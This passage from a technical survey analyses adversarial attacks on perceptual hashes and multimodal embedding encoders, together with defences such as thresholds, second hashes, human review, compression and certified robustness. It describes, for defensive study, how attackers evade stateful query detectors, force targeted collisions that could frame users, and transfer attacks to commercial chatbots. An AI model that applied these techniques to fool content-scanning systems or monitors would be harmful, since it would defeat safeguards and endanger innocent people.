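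The vector also gives an attacker an exact score. The attacker embeds the target once, then calculates the cosine between the target's vector and that of each altered picture. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information, whereas Gemini Embedding 2 returns up to 3,072 numbers, which would be 98,304 bits at 32 bits each. Even its smallest output, 128 numbers, would let the attacker calculate a cosine.

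A company that runs a private encoder inside its own product can withhold the vectors and return only labels or search results. An attacker who adds a picture to a search engine can still use its rank as a rough score, for example by watching it climb from fortieth place to tenth. Showing only a few results, or updating the index slowly, would make that score less useful.

### How a head start weakens the limit

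An attacker can make many of the changes to a picture using surrogate models, where no operator can count the queries. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures altered on public encoders were often closer to the target on the real encoder than the originals were, even when they didn't yet get the attacker's label. The attacker then needed queries only for the remaining changes.

On Titan, the head start cut the average number of queries by only 14 per cent. When the public model is more closely related to the target, the head start can be enough on its own. Every photo altered on one public version of CLIP got the attacker's label on ImageBind, and even a limit of one picture per customer would not have prevented this.

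There is less evidence for hashes. Prokos and colleagues tried surrogate attacks, which failed, but did not test the resulting pictures as a starting point for a query search. A surrogate might therefore still help an attacker with a limited number of queries.

### Spotting runs of similar queries

A query attack submits an unusual number of near-identical images. In the Titan test, an average search submitted about 20,000 versions of the same photo, none of which changed any colour value by more than 16 brightness levels. A service that stores recent submissions can look for such runs and block the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this defence for image classifiers in 2019 and called it stateful detection. Later systems stored a compact fingerprint of each query so that comparing queries took less computation.

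Such detectors stopped standard query attacks but did much worse against attackers who knew about them. Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed this in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). Their attacker learned from the service's refusals how similar two queries could be, then kept later queries just different enough to be accepted. Attacks that had almost always failed against the detectors then succeeded nearly every time, with a practical number of queries. Flagging accounts for later review instead of refusing queries would give the attacker less to learn from, but the attack might be over before anyone reviewed the account.

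Those tests concerned classifiers, and embedding services face further difficulties. Honest customers also submit long runs of similar pictures, such as video frames or photos of one product from several angles. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts, so the service would have to compare submissions across customers. The service might also have promised not to keep customers' pictures. Microsoft states that PhotoDNA's cloud service never stores customer images, so a detector there would have to use digests or other fingerprints.

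Comparing queries by their embeddings is risky, because the attack aims to move the vector while leaving the picture almost unchanged. Later queries in a search may therefore look unrelated to the first. Comparing pixels or perceptual hashes avoids this problem, although an attacker might then try to evade the hash as well. If the attacker prepares the picture entirely on a public encoder, the service sees it only once and has no run of queries to detect.

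## Setting the matching threshold

The matching threshold determines how close an attacker has to bring an altered picture to its target, and an operator has to choose one even if nobody attacks. A looser threshold catches more recompressed, resized or cropped copies, but it also admits more false matches. A tighter threshold forces an attacker to bring the altered picture closer to its target, which may visibly damage the picture, but it also makes evasion easier because a smaller change takes a known picture out of range.

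### How much a looser threshold gains

Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, measured this trade-off using the L2 distance between digests. He used 2,000 photos of cheerleaders, a hard test for false matches because the poses are similar. He then made edited copies and counted how many PhotoDNA still recognised at each threshold.

| Threshold (L2) | Recompressed copies caught | Slightly cropped copies caught | Pictures with a false match |
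|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 46.3% | 0% |
| 125 | 97.2% | 84.0% | 0% |
| 150 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |

Raising the threshold from 100 to 150 doubles the share of slightly cropped copies that PhotoDNA detects, without adding false matches in this set. Above 175, raising it further adds few detections for such mild edits, and false matches soon appear. Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, but warns that a service checking billions of images a day may need a lower one.

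A tighter threshold deters attackers only if a closer match takes more effort or distorts the image more. This is the case for PDQ, where the published black-box attacks had to add heavy noise to get below the recommended threshold. White-box attacks on PhotoDNA can reach a distance of zero, which every threshold accepts, so the choice of threshold there mainly affects accidental matches.

### Why 157 photos cannot set a threshold for billions

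Prokos and colleagues chose thresholds of 90 for PDQ and 1,800 for PhotoDNA because no two of their 157 different photos came closer than that. Their total of 24,492 comparisons is 157 × 156, which counts every pair twice, so they had 12,246 distinct pairs.

Suppose that an operator knows nothing else about how the distances are distributed. After $m$ pairs of unrelated photos, the chance that the next pair is closer than all of them is

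$$\frac{1}{m+1},$$

because each of the $m+1$ pairs is equally likely to be the closest. For 12,246 pairs, that is about 1 in 12,000. If a service compared each upload with a million entries at that rate, an innocent photo would produce about 80 false matches. The true rate may be far lower, but 157 photos can't show that.

A second check for PDQ is to assume that its 256 bits behave like independent coin tosses. Two unrelated digests would then fall within 90 bits of each other roughly once in a million comparisons, so an innocent upload would match about one entry in a list of a million. Under the same assumption, PDQ's recommended limit of 31 bits makes accidental matches negligible. Prokos and colleagues used the 90-bit limit as a baseline for their attacks, but a large service shouldn't adopt it.

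A service can work backwards from the number of false matches it can tolerate. With $N$ uploads a day, $M$ entries in the list and a probability $p$ that an unrelated pair matches, the expected number of false matches per day is

$$F = N M p .$$

Steinebach cites a figure of 300,000 images from the UK's Internet Watch Foundation. With a list of that size and a billion uploads a day, keeping false matches to one a day requires $p$ to be about 1 in 300 trillion. If a test finds no false match in $k$ independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/k$, at 95 per cent confidence. Confirming a rate that low would take about 900 trillion comparisons, or every pair among 42 million photos. Even that is optimistic, since pairs that share a photo aren't independent.

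The thresholds also have to catch real copies, and here the published results conflict. Prokos and colleagues report that PhotoDNA, at 1,800, recognised only 43 per cent of one set of compressed copies and 34 per cent of another. They used the L1 distance, but for two digests $x$ and $y$ of 144 numbers each, the two distances are related by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{144}|x_i-y_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{144}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144}(x_i-y_i)^2} .$$

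Any pair within an L2 distance of 150 is therefore also within an L1 distance of 12 × 150 = 1,800. At an L2 threshold of 150, Steinebach's test caught nearly 99 per cent of recompressed copies, so the looser L1 threshold should have caught at least as many copies of the same pictures. Different pictures could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The two studies may have counted missed copies differently.

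### Accidental matches among photos of faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested for accidental matches on a much larger scale, looking for different-looking pictures that matched among 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, none of them altered to force a match. They chose faces because child abuse images often contain them, as do the photos on most people's phones. They also tested a set of photos without people and found no false matches there with either hash.

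NeuralHash produced its first natural collision after about $2^{16}$ faces. A set of $2^{16}$ pictures contains

$$\frac{2^{16}(2^{16}-1)}{2} \approx 2^{31}$$

pairs. An ideal 96-bit hash gives any one pair the same digest with probability $2^{-96}$, so the expected number of collisions would be

$$2^{31}\times 2^{-96} = 2^{-65},$$

or about 1 in 37 billion billion. A collision at this point can't be bad luck. On faces, NeuralHash has about as many accidental collisions as an ideal hash of only 31 bits.

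Part of the cause is that some bits are lopsided. If bit $i$ equals 1 for a share $p_i$ of pictures and the bits are independent, two digests are identical with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{96}\big(p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\big).$$

On photos without people, every bit was 1 between 35 and 65 per cent of the time. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. This imbalance alone would only reduce the number of pictures expected before the first collision from about $2^{48}$ to $2^{43.5}$. Most of the remaining gap must come from bits that change together, probably because faces look alike and the network places them in a small part of its embedding space.

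Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their work as the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer had already reported some in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions* (2021). Hugo Hacker News' *ImageNet contains naturally occurring Apple NeuralHash collisions* (2021) quotes two collisions among 1.43 million pictures. Dwyer's figure of 2 trillion pairs again counts each pair twice.

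The table makes the two studies comparable by dividing the number of distinct pairs by the number of accidental matches. For the faces, it leaves out the 4,629 duplicates that the researchers identified.

| Hash and threshold | Pictures | Accidental matches | First match after | Pairs per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical digests | 1.43 million varied photos | 2 | not given | 510 billion |
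| NeuralHash, identical digests | 198,000 faces | 12 | 70,000 pictures | 1.6 billion |
| PhotoDNA, L2 distance up to 150 | 198,000 faces | 1 | 131,000 pictures ($2^{17}$) | 20 billion |
| PhotoDNA, L2 distance up to 175 | 198,000 faces | 32 | 25,000 pictures ($2^{14.6}$) | 610 million |

NeuralHash confused faces about 300 times as often as it confused varied photos. An error rate measured on a general collection can therefore be badly wrong for a particular kind of picture. Blurring made collisions more common, and among heavily blurred faces the first one came after only about 3,100 pictures. A newer version of NeuralHash, which Apple put on its computers around the end of 2023, also produced 12 collisions among the unblurred faces.

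For PhotoDNA, raising the threshold from 150 to 175 multiplied the accidental matches by 32. Steinebach saw none at either setting, which is consistent with this increase. His largest test compared 600 pictures with a collection of 160,000, or about 96 million comparisons. At the rate for faces, the expected number of matches at 175 would have been only 0.16.

In the same experiment, NeuralHash gave different digests to 65 per cent of the duplicates, and PhotoDNA missed 24 per cent at a threshold of 150 and 18 per cent at 175. These shares are much higher than Steinebach's, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted pictures with a different filter or a very similar pose as duplicates. They tested NeuralHash only for identical digests. Accepting near-matches would recover some of the missed copies but add false matches.

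Their set does not fully represent real uploads. It consists mostly of frontal portraits of celebrities, over 70 per cent of them white, and portraits in the same style probably collide more often than ordinary snapshots. The researchers asked organisations that hold child abuse images for help with a more direct test, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper.

### What the published error rates measure

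Apple promised that its system would have less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging any given account. The European Commission gives PhotoDNA's false-positive rate as at most 1 in 50 billion. These two numbers can't be compared directly because they have different denominators, and the same is true of most of the test results that people compare with them.

| Figure | Counted per | Origin |
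|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 trillion (Apple) | account and year | Calculation that assumes a rate per photo and requires 30 matches |
| 3 in 100 million (Apple) | photo checked against the whole list | Apple's own test |
| 1 in 50 billion (PhotoDNA) | image, or perhaps comparison | Unpublished method |
| 12 in 20 billion (NeuralHash) | pair of face photos | Test on celebrity portraits |
| 0.01% (NeuralHash) | picture that collides with any other in the set | The same test |

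Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid set requirements in 2008 for any technology that would detect child abuse images, including that it misclassify at most 1 image in 50 billion. The later estimate of PhotoDNA's error rate is identical to this target, which its makers had set beforehand. Steinebach mentions an even lower claim, of less than 1 in 1 trillion, and suspects that it mixes measurements with mathematical assumptions.

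The 2008 wording refers to images, and each uploaded image is compared with the whole list, so its chance of a false match is about $Mp$. With 300,000 entries and the rates for faces, PhotoDNA would wrongly match about one photo in 65,000 at a threshold of 150, and one in 2,000 at 175. These are worst cases, since they assume that every upload and every entry resembles a celebrity portrait. Even so, the rate at 150 is about 770,000 times the claimed rate, and the unusual photos don't easily explain so large a gap.

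If the claim instead refers to single comparisons, the evidence against it is much weaker. One match in 20 billion pairs is compatible with a true rate from 1 in 3.5 billion to 1 in 770 billion, which includes the claimed 1 in 50 billion. At a threshold of 175, the claim fails under either interpretation.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reject the claim more firmly, but they compare it with the share of pictures that collide with any other picture in the same set, which grows as the set grows. They project a share of 5.5 per cent for NeuralHash in a set of 100 million faces, and 16 per cent for PhotoDNA at 175. A scanning service doesn't compare its users' photos with one another, so these percentages don't predict how many users it would wrongly flag. They also cite Meta's reported false-positive rate of 0.12 per cent for 2024, after appeals, as consistent with their own. That rate is presumably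 a share of the content Meta had already flagged, which would be yet another denominator.

### Why Apple required 30 matches

Apple required an account to have 30 matches before the company could decrypt them, so that it did not have to rely on NeuralHash being right about any one photo. According to its security review, Apple compared 100 million photos with digests from NCMEC's collection and found 3 false matches. For safety, it then assumed a false-match rate of one in a million per photo and a library larger than any that existed, and chose a number of matches that kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

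If false matches are independent, their number in a library of $n$ photos approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = np$. The chance of at least 30 is

$$P(K\ge 30)=\sum_{k=30}^{\infty} e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

At Apple's assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photos would have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one false match, but only about a $3\times10^{-63}$ chance of 30. The chance of 30 stays below one in a trillion even for 5.7 million photos. Requiring many matches therefore protects against independent, accidental matches far better than a small improvement in the hash would.

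The calculation depends on the assumed false-match rate. Apple describes its margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate of one in a million is 33 times the measured rate. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures and found no false matches, but a test of that size can't exclude a rate of 6 in a million, six times the supposed worst case. Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos. It also objected that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of images alike, and the results on faces support this.

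If the list had 300,000 entries and a library contained only photos like the celebrity portraits, NeuralHash would wrongly match about one photo in 5,400. A library of 10,000 such photos would still have a negligible chance of reaching 30 false matches. A library of 100,000 would have an expected 18 false matches and a chance of about 0.8 per cent of reaching 30, which is billions of times the promised rate. Few people own such a library, but the protection disappears quickly once the expected number of false matches approaches the threshold.

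False matches may also come in groups, because people take bursts of nearly identical photos, which a perceptual hash is supposed to treat as the same picture. If one photo falsely matches an entry, the others probably will too, and a burst of 30 could reach the limit by itself unless the system counts repeated digests only once.

An attacker who sends altered pictures produces matches on purpose, so the small probabilities no longer multiply. The white-box attack on NeuralHash by Struppek and colleagues forced a match for about 91 per cent of pictures. At that rate, 30 matches take about 33 pictures if the attacker knows which digests are on the list, and more if they have to guess. The rule therefore raises the number of pictures needed to frame someone from one to a few dozen, all of which the same program can make. The attacker also needs the victim to save them to the account, which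 is probably harder than making them.

Apple also couldn't have seen an attack building up, because the phone would have hidden the number of matches on an account below the limit by mixing in dummy records that Apple's servers couldn't tell from real ones. Apple recognised that altered pictures might push an account over the limit. According to a passage quoted by Educated Guesswork, it planned a second, independent hash for this case.

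### Why no similarity cut-off separates genuine matches from attacks

In an embedding system, the counterpart to a hash-distance threshold is a minimum cosine similarity, but it would not reliably separate genuine pairs from attacks, because the scores that Zhang and colleagues measured on ImageBind overlap. Genuine pairs averaged 0.29, while white-box attacks scored 0.96 and query-only attacks scored 0.26. The query-only attacks still succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

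The next table estimates what each cut-off would let through, based on the reported means and standard deviations and the assumption that the scores are normally distributed.

| Minimum cosine | Genuine pairs accepted | Unrelated pairs accepted | Query-only attacks accepted | White-box attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 96% | 1% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 78% | under 0.1% | 61% | 100% |
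| 0.30 | 40% | under 0.1% | 16% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 11% | under 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

A cut-off of 0.20 rejects nearly all unrelated pairs and keeps nearly all genuine ones, but it hardly affects either attack. A cut-off high enough to stop most of the query-only attacks also rejects most genuine pairs.

Even the cut-off of 0.30 works less well than it appears to, because most of those searches stopped early. The longer search of 100,000 queries averaged 0.37, and by the same estimate about 83 per cent of its pictures would pass the cut-off, twice the share of genuine pairs that would. The cut-off would force the attacker to make more queries, but most of the burden would fall on honest users.

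An operator might instead reject pairs that are suspiciously close. A cosine of 0.96 between a photo and a label is far higher than a genuine pair would score, so an upper limit would catch a white-box attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about the limit could stop at a cosine of about 0.3, which is enough to change a label. An upper limit might be more useful in front of an image generator, where weak matches often fail. But the longer query search made the generator draw the target 38 per cent of the time with a mean cosine of only 0.37, so the limit would have to be very close to the genuine scores to prevent that.

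The right threshold also depends on which media the system is comparing. With ImageBind, genuine pairs of a sound and its label had an average similarity of 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.10, while sounds and unrelated labels averaged 0.01. The two groups overlap heavily even without an attack. With Amazon's Titan, genuine pairs of a photo and its label averaged 0.47. A threshold that suits one encoder or pair of media may therefore accept almost everything, or almost nothing, on another.

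Fixed thresholds make more sense when a system uses embeddings to find copies of the same picture. On ImageBind, photos and their lightly edited copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, far above the 0.29 for photos and labels. But an operator who wants to recognise edited copies has to set the threshold below 0.88, and white-box attacks reached 0.96 against text targets. If these attacks can get as close to a picture, the images they produce would pass the threshold too. PhotoDNA has the same problem with exact collisions.

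Many embedding systems, including zero-shot classifiers and search engines, have no fixed threshold because they take the closest candidate however far away it is. The operator could require the closest candidate to lead the runner-up by some margin and have the system refuse to answer otherwise. But the query-only attack already rewards changes that move the picture away from rival labels as well as towards the target, so an attacker could continue the search until the lead was large enough. Genuine inputs are not altered to increase their lead, and ImageBind labelled only 67 per cent of unaltered photos correctly even without a required margin.

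## Second checks, human review and more robust encoders

An operator who can't find a safe threshold can add a second check, so that a false match must pass both. The second check might be another hash, another encoder, a person, or the same function run on a cleaned-up copy of the picture. More ambitiously, the operator can train a new matching function that resists altered pictures.

### A second matching function

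Under Apple's plan, once an account had passed the 30-match limit, Apple's servers would have run a second perceptual hash on the matching pictures, and only those that matched again would have gone to a human reviewer. Apple kept the design of the second hash private.

How much this helps against accidents depends on whether the two functions confuse the same pictures. If $A$ and $B$ are the events that an unrelated picture passes the first and the second check, then

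$$P(A \text{ and } B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

In Apple's own test, NeuralHash falsely matched 3 photos in 100 million. Suppose the second hash falsely matches one unrelated photo in 10,000. If the two hashes err independently, about 3 photos in a trillion will falsely match on both. If the second hash instead falsely matches one in ten of the photos that NeuralHash falsely matches, the rate is 3 in a billion, a thousand times higher. Educated Guesswork speculated that Apple's second hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features, and suggested that Apple publish figures on how far the two overlapped.

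An attacker who can run both functions doesn't have to rely on chance, because they can alter an image to target both at once. Matching a NeuralHash digest and a PhotoDNA digest exactly would require satisfying 96 + 144 = 240 conditions, and a 360 by 360 pixel colour image has 388,800 values to adjust. A double collision is therefore probably possible, though it might need more visible changes than a single collision.

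A private second hash is harder to fool because the attacker can't run it or see its output, and can only hope that a picture made for NeuralHash also matches under the second hash. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that this often works between deep hashes with the same base network, but rarely between deep and shallow hashes. Apple would therefore have gained most from a second hash of a quite different design. Such a hash also protects against planted entries. If an attacker alters an illegal picture to share an innocent picture's NeuralHash digest, the two pictures would normally still have different digests under the second hash, so the innocent picture would fail the second check.

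Another suggestion from 2021 was to use CLIP to check NeuralHash matches. The service would compare the CLIP embeddings of the upload and the listed picture, and reject the match if they were far apart. CLIP embeddings reflect what a picture shows, so this would catch most accidental collisions. It would also catch most pictures that an attacker had altered to cause a NeuralHash collision without also targeting CLIP. For example, a photo of a dog altered to have the same NeuralHash digest as a photo of a house would still have the CLIP embedding of a dog photo.

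The later attacks on shared embedding spaces make CLIP a weak second check against anyone who knows it is being used. CLIP is public, so the attacker has white-box access to both CLIP and NeuralHash. Zhang and colleagues also made single pictures that misled encoders built on two different versions of CLIP, so one alteration can work on more than one network. Having to meet NeuralHash's 96 exact conditions as well makes the task harder, but there is no clear reason it should be impossible. A version of CLIP that the operator has privately trained further might resist attacks better, although attacks prepared on public versions of CLIP work on many commercial chatbots.

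Two checks are therefore likely to fail together if they share early processing steps, if both make errors on the same kinds of images, or if the attacker has both functions or very similar ones.

### Human review

A targeted collision has to look harmless, or the victim wouldn't keep it or pass it on. A reviewer who opens it will therefore usually see at once that it isn't the listed picture. The attacker can't easily fix this, because a picture that deceived the reviewer would no longer look harmless to the victim. The attacker could, however, start from lawful pornography, which a reviewer might misjudge, especially in the low-resolution copies that Apple planned to use.

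Educated Guesswork describes human review as the last safeguard against forged matches, but one that would probably not cope with a large number of them. If an attacker got 30 altered pictures into each of 100,000 accounts, reviewing all 3 million at ten seconds each would take one person about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. A private second hash would remove most of these pictures before anyone had to look at them, which may be its main value.

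Human review takes away little privacy on a service that can already read its users' files, but on an encrypted service, each false match lets a stranger see a private photo. A second hash reduces the number of photos that reviewers see, but Apple's servers could have run it only after decrypting the copies, so the company would already have had readable copies. Review also comes too late to stop an attacker who wants to trace who forwarded a picture, because the match itself reveals who did.

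Hash matches are rare and lead to serious action, so a service can justify having someone check them. A search engine that uses embeddings, handles a million searches a day and returns ten results for each produces 10 million matches a day, with nothing to show which are suspicious. A language model that answers from the top result, or a tool that describes pictures to blind people, passes on any error without anyone comparing the picture with the output.

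Embedding systems can still use human review where a match has serious consequences, such as the removal of a post. In content moderation, reviewers can clear harmless pictures that an attacker has made look dangerous to the system, but they never see the harmful pictures that the system has passed as safe.

### Compressing the picture and checking its consistency

Adversarial alterations often consist of fine detail that JPEG compression removes, so a service can compress each picture before the encoder processes it. Zhang and colleagues tested this first on ordinary altered photos, then on photos from an adaptive attack that accounted for the compression.

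| Attack | Compressed first? | ImageBind: mean cosine with target | ImageBind: gets attacker's label | AudioCLIP: mean cosine with target | AudioCLIP: gets attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.17 | 5% | 0.07 | 27% |
| Adaptive | No | 0.36 | 72% | 0.23 | 98% |
| Adaptive | Yes | 0.40 | 88% | 0.21 | 94% |

Compression was an almost complete defence for ImageBind only when the attacker didn't know about it. Against an adaptive attack it still weakened the match, but the attack reached a cosine similarity of 0.40, which is enough to change a label. Image generators need a closer match, so compression may protect them better, but the adaptive test covered only labelling.

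The same researchers tried a consistency check, which compares a picture's embedding with the embeddings of slightly edited copies. They used six kinds of edit: compression, blurring, small shifts and rotations, colour changes, mirroring and changes of perspective. On ImageBind, unaltered photos had an average cosine of 0.88 with their edited copies, while photos altered by an ordinary attack had 0.37. Photos from the adaptive attack scored 0.78, close enough to the unaltered photos for the two groups to overlap.

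If the scores are normally distributed, the reported means and standard deviations give a rough idea of how well a cut-off would work. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5 per cent of unaltered photos would catch nearly all the ordinary altered photos on ImageBind but only about 45 per cent of the adaptive ones. On AudioCLIP, where the adaptive photos averaged 0.68, it would catch about 85 per cent of them. These estimates probably overstate how well the check works, because the attacker had prepared the photos to survive compression but not the other five edits.

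A similar check might expose some targeted collisions in perceptual hashing. An attack on a binary digest often pushes the values behind the bits only just past their cut-offs, so recompressing the picture could flip some of them back. An attacker who expected this could push the values further, but the changes to the picture would be more visible.

### Redrawing the picture

In late 2025, Akbarian and colleagues proposed cleaning pictures with a generative model. Their best version used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a much shorter description and then redraws it with some randomness. They redrew each picture ten times, ran the rest of the system on each version, and took the most common label. The table shows the labels a classifier gave to pictures generated from ImageBind embeddings.

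| Input and defence | Attacker's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photos, no defence | 62% | 0% |
| Altered photos, JPEG compression | 0% | 25% |
| Altered photos, small shifts and rotations | 0% | 32% |
| Altered photos, one VAE redrawing | 0% | 22% |
| Altered photos, ten VAE redrawings | 0% | 43% |
| Unaltered photos, no defence | 0% | 42% |

The attacker's label was among the top five for 90 per cent of the pictures without a defence and for 2 per cent with the ten redrawings. Simple compression removed the attacker's target equally well. The advantage of redrawing is that the system recovers the correct content about as often as it does without an attack.

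Akbarian and colleagues put the extra computing time at less than 2 per cent. That figure seems to cover only the redrawing, but a majority vote also requires running the generator and classifier on every version. A search index would need a different method of combining the versions, because it stores vectors and has no labels to vote on.

The attacker in these tests had made the photos without knowing about the defence. The researchers also ran one adaptive test, in which the attacker had the VAE and could follow gradients through it. None of the attacks reached the required cosine of 0.8 within 3,000 steps, and most ended below 0.19. Without the defence, most attacks reached it in fewer than 1,000 steps.

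This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers attribute the attack's failure partly to disrupted gradients, and a defence that disrupts gradients can stop one attack method while leaving harmful alterations that another method could find. A stronger test would include attacks that approximate the gradient or do without it. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) found that DISCO, an earlier defence that also cleans up pictures, was extremely vulnerable to a standard gradient attack despite its reported robustness.

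### What a certificate guarantees

Tests against particular attacks leave open the possibility that a better attack will succeed. A certificate is a proof that rules out every attack within a stated limit. Let $M(r,q)$ be the system's decision, match or no match, for a stored picture $r$ and an upload $q$. A certified radius $R$ means that

$$M(r,q+\delta)=M(r,q)\quad\text{for every alteration } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert<R .$$

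The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, but it doesn't cover larger alterations, and it usually doesn't cover crops or rotations, which change many pixels substantially. The type of attack it rules out depends on which decision the certificate protects. If $q$ is a genuine copy of $r$, a certificate that they will still match rules out evasion. To rule out a targeted collision, the operator needs a certificate for every entry in the list that an innocent picture will still not match it.

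Most published certificates for perceptual hashes cover only evasion. A hash that gave every picture the same digest would match every innocent picture, yet it would still pass a test for evasion because no alteration could stop a copy from matching.

### Hashes trained to resist attack

Singhi and colleagues ran into exactly this problem with DinoHash, a 96-bit hash that they built on the public image network DINOv2. They used adversarial training, which alters pictures during training and adjusts the network to withstand the alterations. At first they rewarded the network for giving each altered picture the same digest as its original, and it learned to give every picture the same digest. They solved this by tying the new hash $H$ to the digests of the original hash $H_0$:

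$$\min_H \sum_i \max_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \lVert H(x_i')-H_0(x_i)\rVert_1 .$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst alteration $x_i'$ that changes no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to withstand it.

In a white-box evasion test with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, DinoHash scored 64.8 per cent and NeuralHash scored zero. The paper labels this score only "performance". If it is the share of bits that stayed the same, about 34 of DinoHash's 96 bits changed, far more than the paper's example threshold of 8 bits. *Double Down on Defense* later reported evading DinoHash with every picture, using larger changes.

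Singhi and colleagues did not measure targeted collisions. They argue that encrypting the database makes such collisions impossible because attackers can't read the digests. However, anyone who has the hash function and a picture registered in the database can compute that picture's digest. The same was true of Apple's hidden list.

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents hashes trained to have provable resistance to attack. The networks imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ. To certify a picture, a program starts with the range of values that each pixel could take after an alteration within a set limit, then calculates the range that each layer of the network could produce. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, and a layer doubles it and subtracts 1, the result lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The final ranges cover every alteration within the limit. If the digest in those ranges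 farthest from the original's is still within the matching threshold, no evasion attack within the limit can succeed.

Yang and colleagues certified 100 per cent of their test photos against evasion by changes of up to 8 brightness levels, compared with 0.01 per cent for a network with ordinary adversarial training. The photos measured only 64 by 64 pixels, and the PhotoDNA threshold was 1,800, which is loose and so makes evasion easier to rule out.

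Unusually, *CertPHash* also offers a certificate against collisions, but only for small pictures of handwritten digits and a four-layer network. For each picture, the program works backwards from the digest to find which inputs could produce a matching digest. It certifies a pair of pictures if their sets of inputs don't overlap. At PDQ's loose threshold of 90, the certified rate was 95.41 per cent.

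White-box attacks nevertheless forced matches for 21 per cent of the digits. Both figures can be right because the program searched only within 96 brightness levels of each picture, while a targeted collision starts from a different picture that may be far outside that range.

The attacks on real photos are more informative about targeted collisions. Yang and colleagues tried to make 6,000 celebrity photos match any of 6,000 pornographic pictures, always aiming for the closest digest. Only 0.04 per cent of the attacks succeeded with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, and 21 per cent did with up to 32. The loose threshold makes this result more impressive, because it lets the attacker stop further from the target. Still, these tests do not prove that the hash is robust, and the pictures were again only 64 by 64 pixels.

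*Double Down on Defense* casts doubt on whether these hashes are usable. In its tests, the imitation of PhotoDNA matched 5.9 per cent of unrelated pairs, and the imitation of PDQ matched all of them. Yang and colleagues report hardly any false matches. The papers used different picture sizes and thresholds, which may explain the conflict. An operator should still measure false matches on its own photos before adopting such a hash.

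### Strengthening an existing hash

*Double Down on Defense* proposed DualShield in August 2026 to strengthen an existing hash without retraining it. The first part, smoothing, adds random noise to both pictures being compared before hashing them, repeats the comparison thousands of times and takes the majority decision. The second part, hardening, slightly alters a picture before publication so that later copies match more reliably. The table gives average evasion rates for eight hashes and three sizes of attack.

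| | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

The white-box rate with both defences rose from 0.09 per cent for the smallest attacks to 30.8 per cent for the largest. The attacker knew the defence, but the paper describes optimising the altered picture against the hardened original and applying the smoothing afterwards. An attack that accounted for the noise throughout might do better.

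Hardening provides much of the protection, but it works only for pictures that the operator or owner can alter before anyone else has a copy. That suits a photo agency or an AI image company, but not a list of illegal pictures already in circulation. Smoothing needs the stored picture itself, or digests of many noisy versions of it, but technology companies usually receive a single digest from NCMEC. SSCD, one of the eight hashes, also went from missing 0.5 per cent of ordinary edited copies to missing 23.6 per cent.

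DualShield's certificate follows from the majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and noisy comparisons match with probability at least $p$, no alteration smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the decision, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.13. Even if all 5,000 comparisons match, the test can establish only that $p$ is at least 0.9986, which gives a radius of 0.2993.

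Seven of the eight hashes had exactly this average of 0.2993, including the imitation of PDQ that matched every unrelated pair. The reported radius therefore mostly reflects the amount of noise and the number of comparisons.

The paper does not cover targeted collisions. It tests 2,000 random pairs of unrelated pictures for each hash, which shows whether the defence causes accidental matches but not whether an attacker can force them. The formula could also certify that a non-matching pair will stay that way, but the paper reports radii only for genuine pairs.

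Certified radii from different papers can be compared only if they are in the same units. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and an alteration of size $R$ is spread evenly over $n$ of them, each value changes by $255R/\sqrt{n}$ brightness levels.

| Figure | Picture size | Change per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| DualShield, certified radius of 0.3 | 512 × 512 | 0.09 levels |
| *CertPHash*, certified radius of 0.2 | 64 × 64 | 0.46 levels |
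| DualShield, smallest attack (40) | 512 × 512 | 11.5 levels |
| DualShield, largest attack (180) | 512 × 512 | 52 levels |

The smaller radius covers a change about five times as large, because it applies to a much smaller picture. *Double Down on Defense* gives its radius in "normalized-input coordinates", and the first row assumes that these also run from 0 to 1. If so, changing every colour value by one brightness level makes a change almost twelve times the certified radius. The smallest attack in the tests was more than 130 times the radius, so the certificate does not cover the tested attacks and the evidence for DualShield's low evasion rates is experimental.

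### More robust shared encoders

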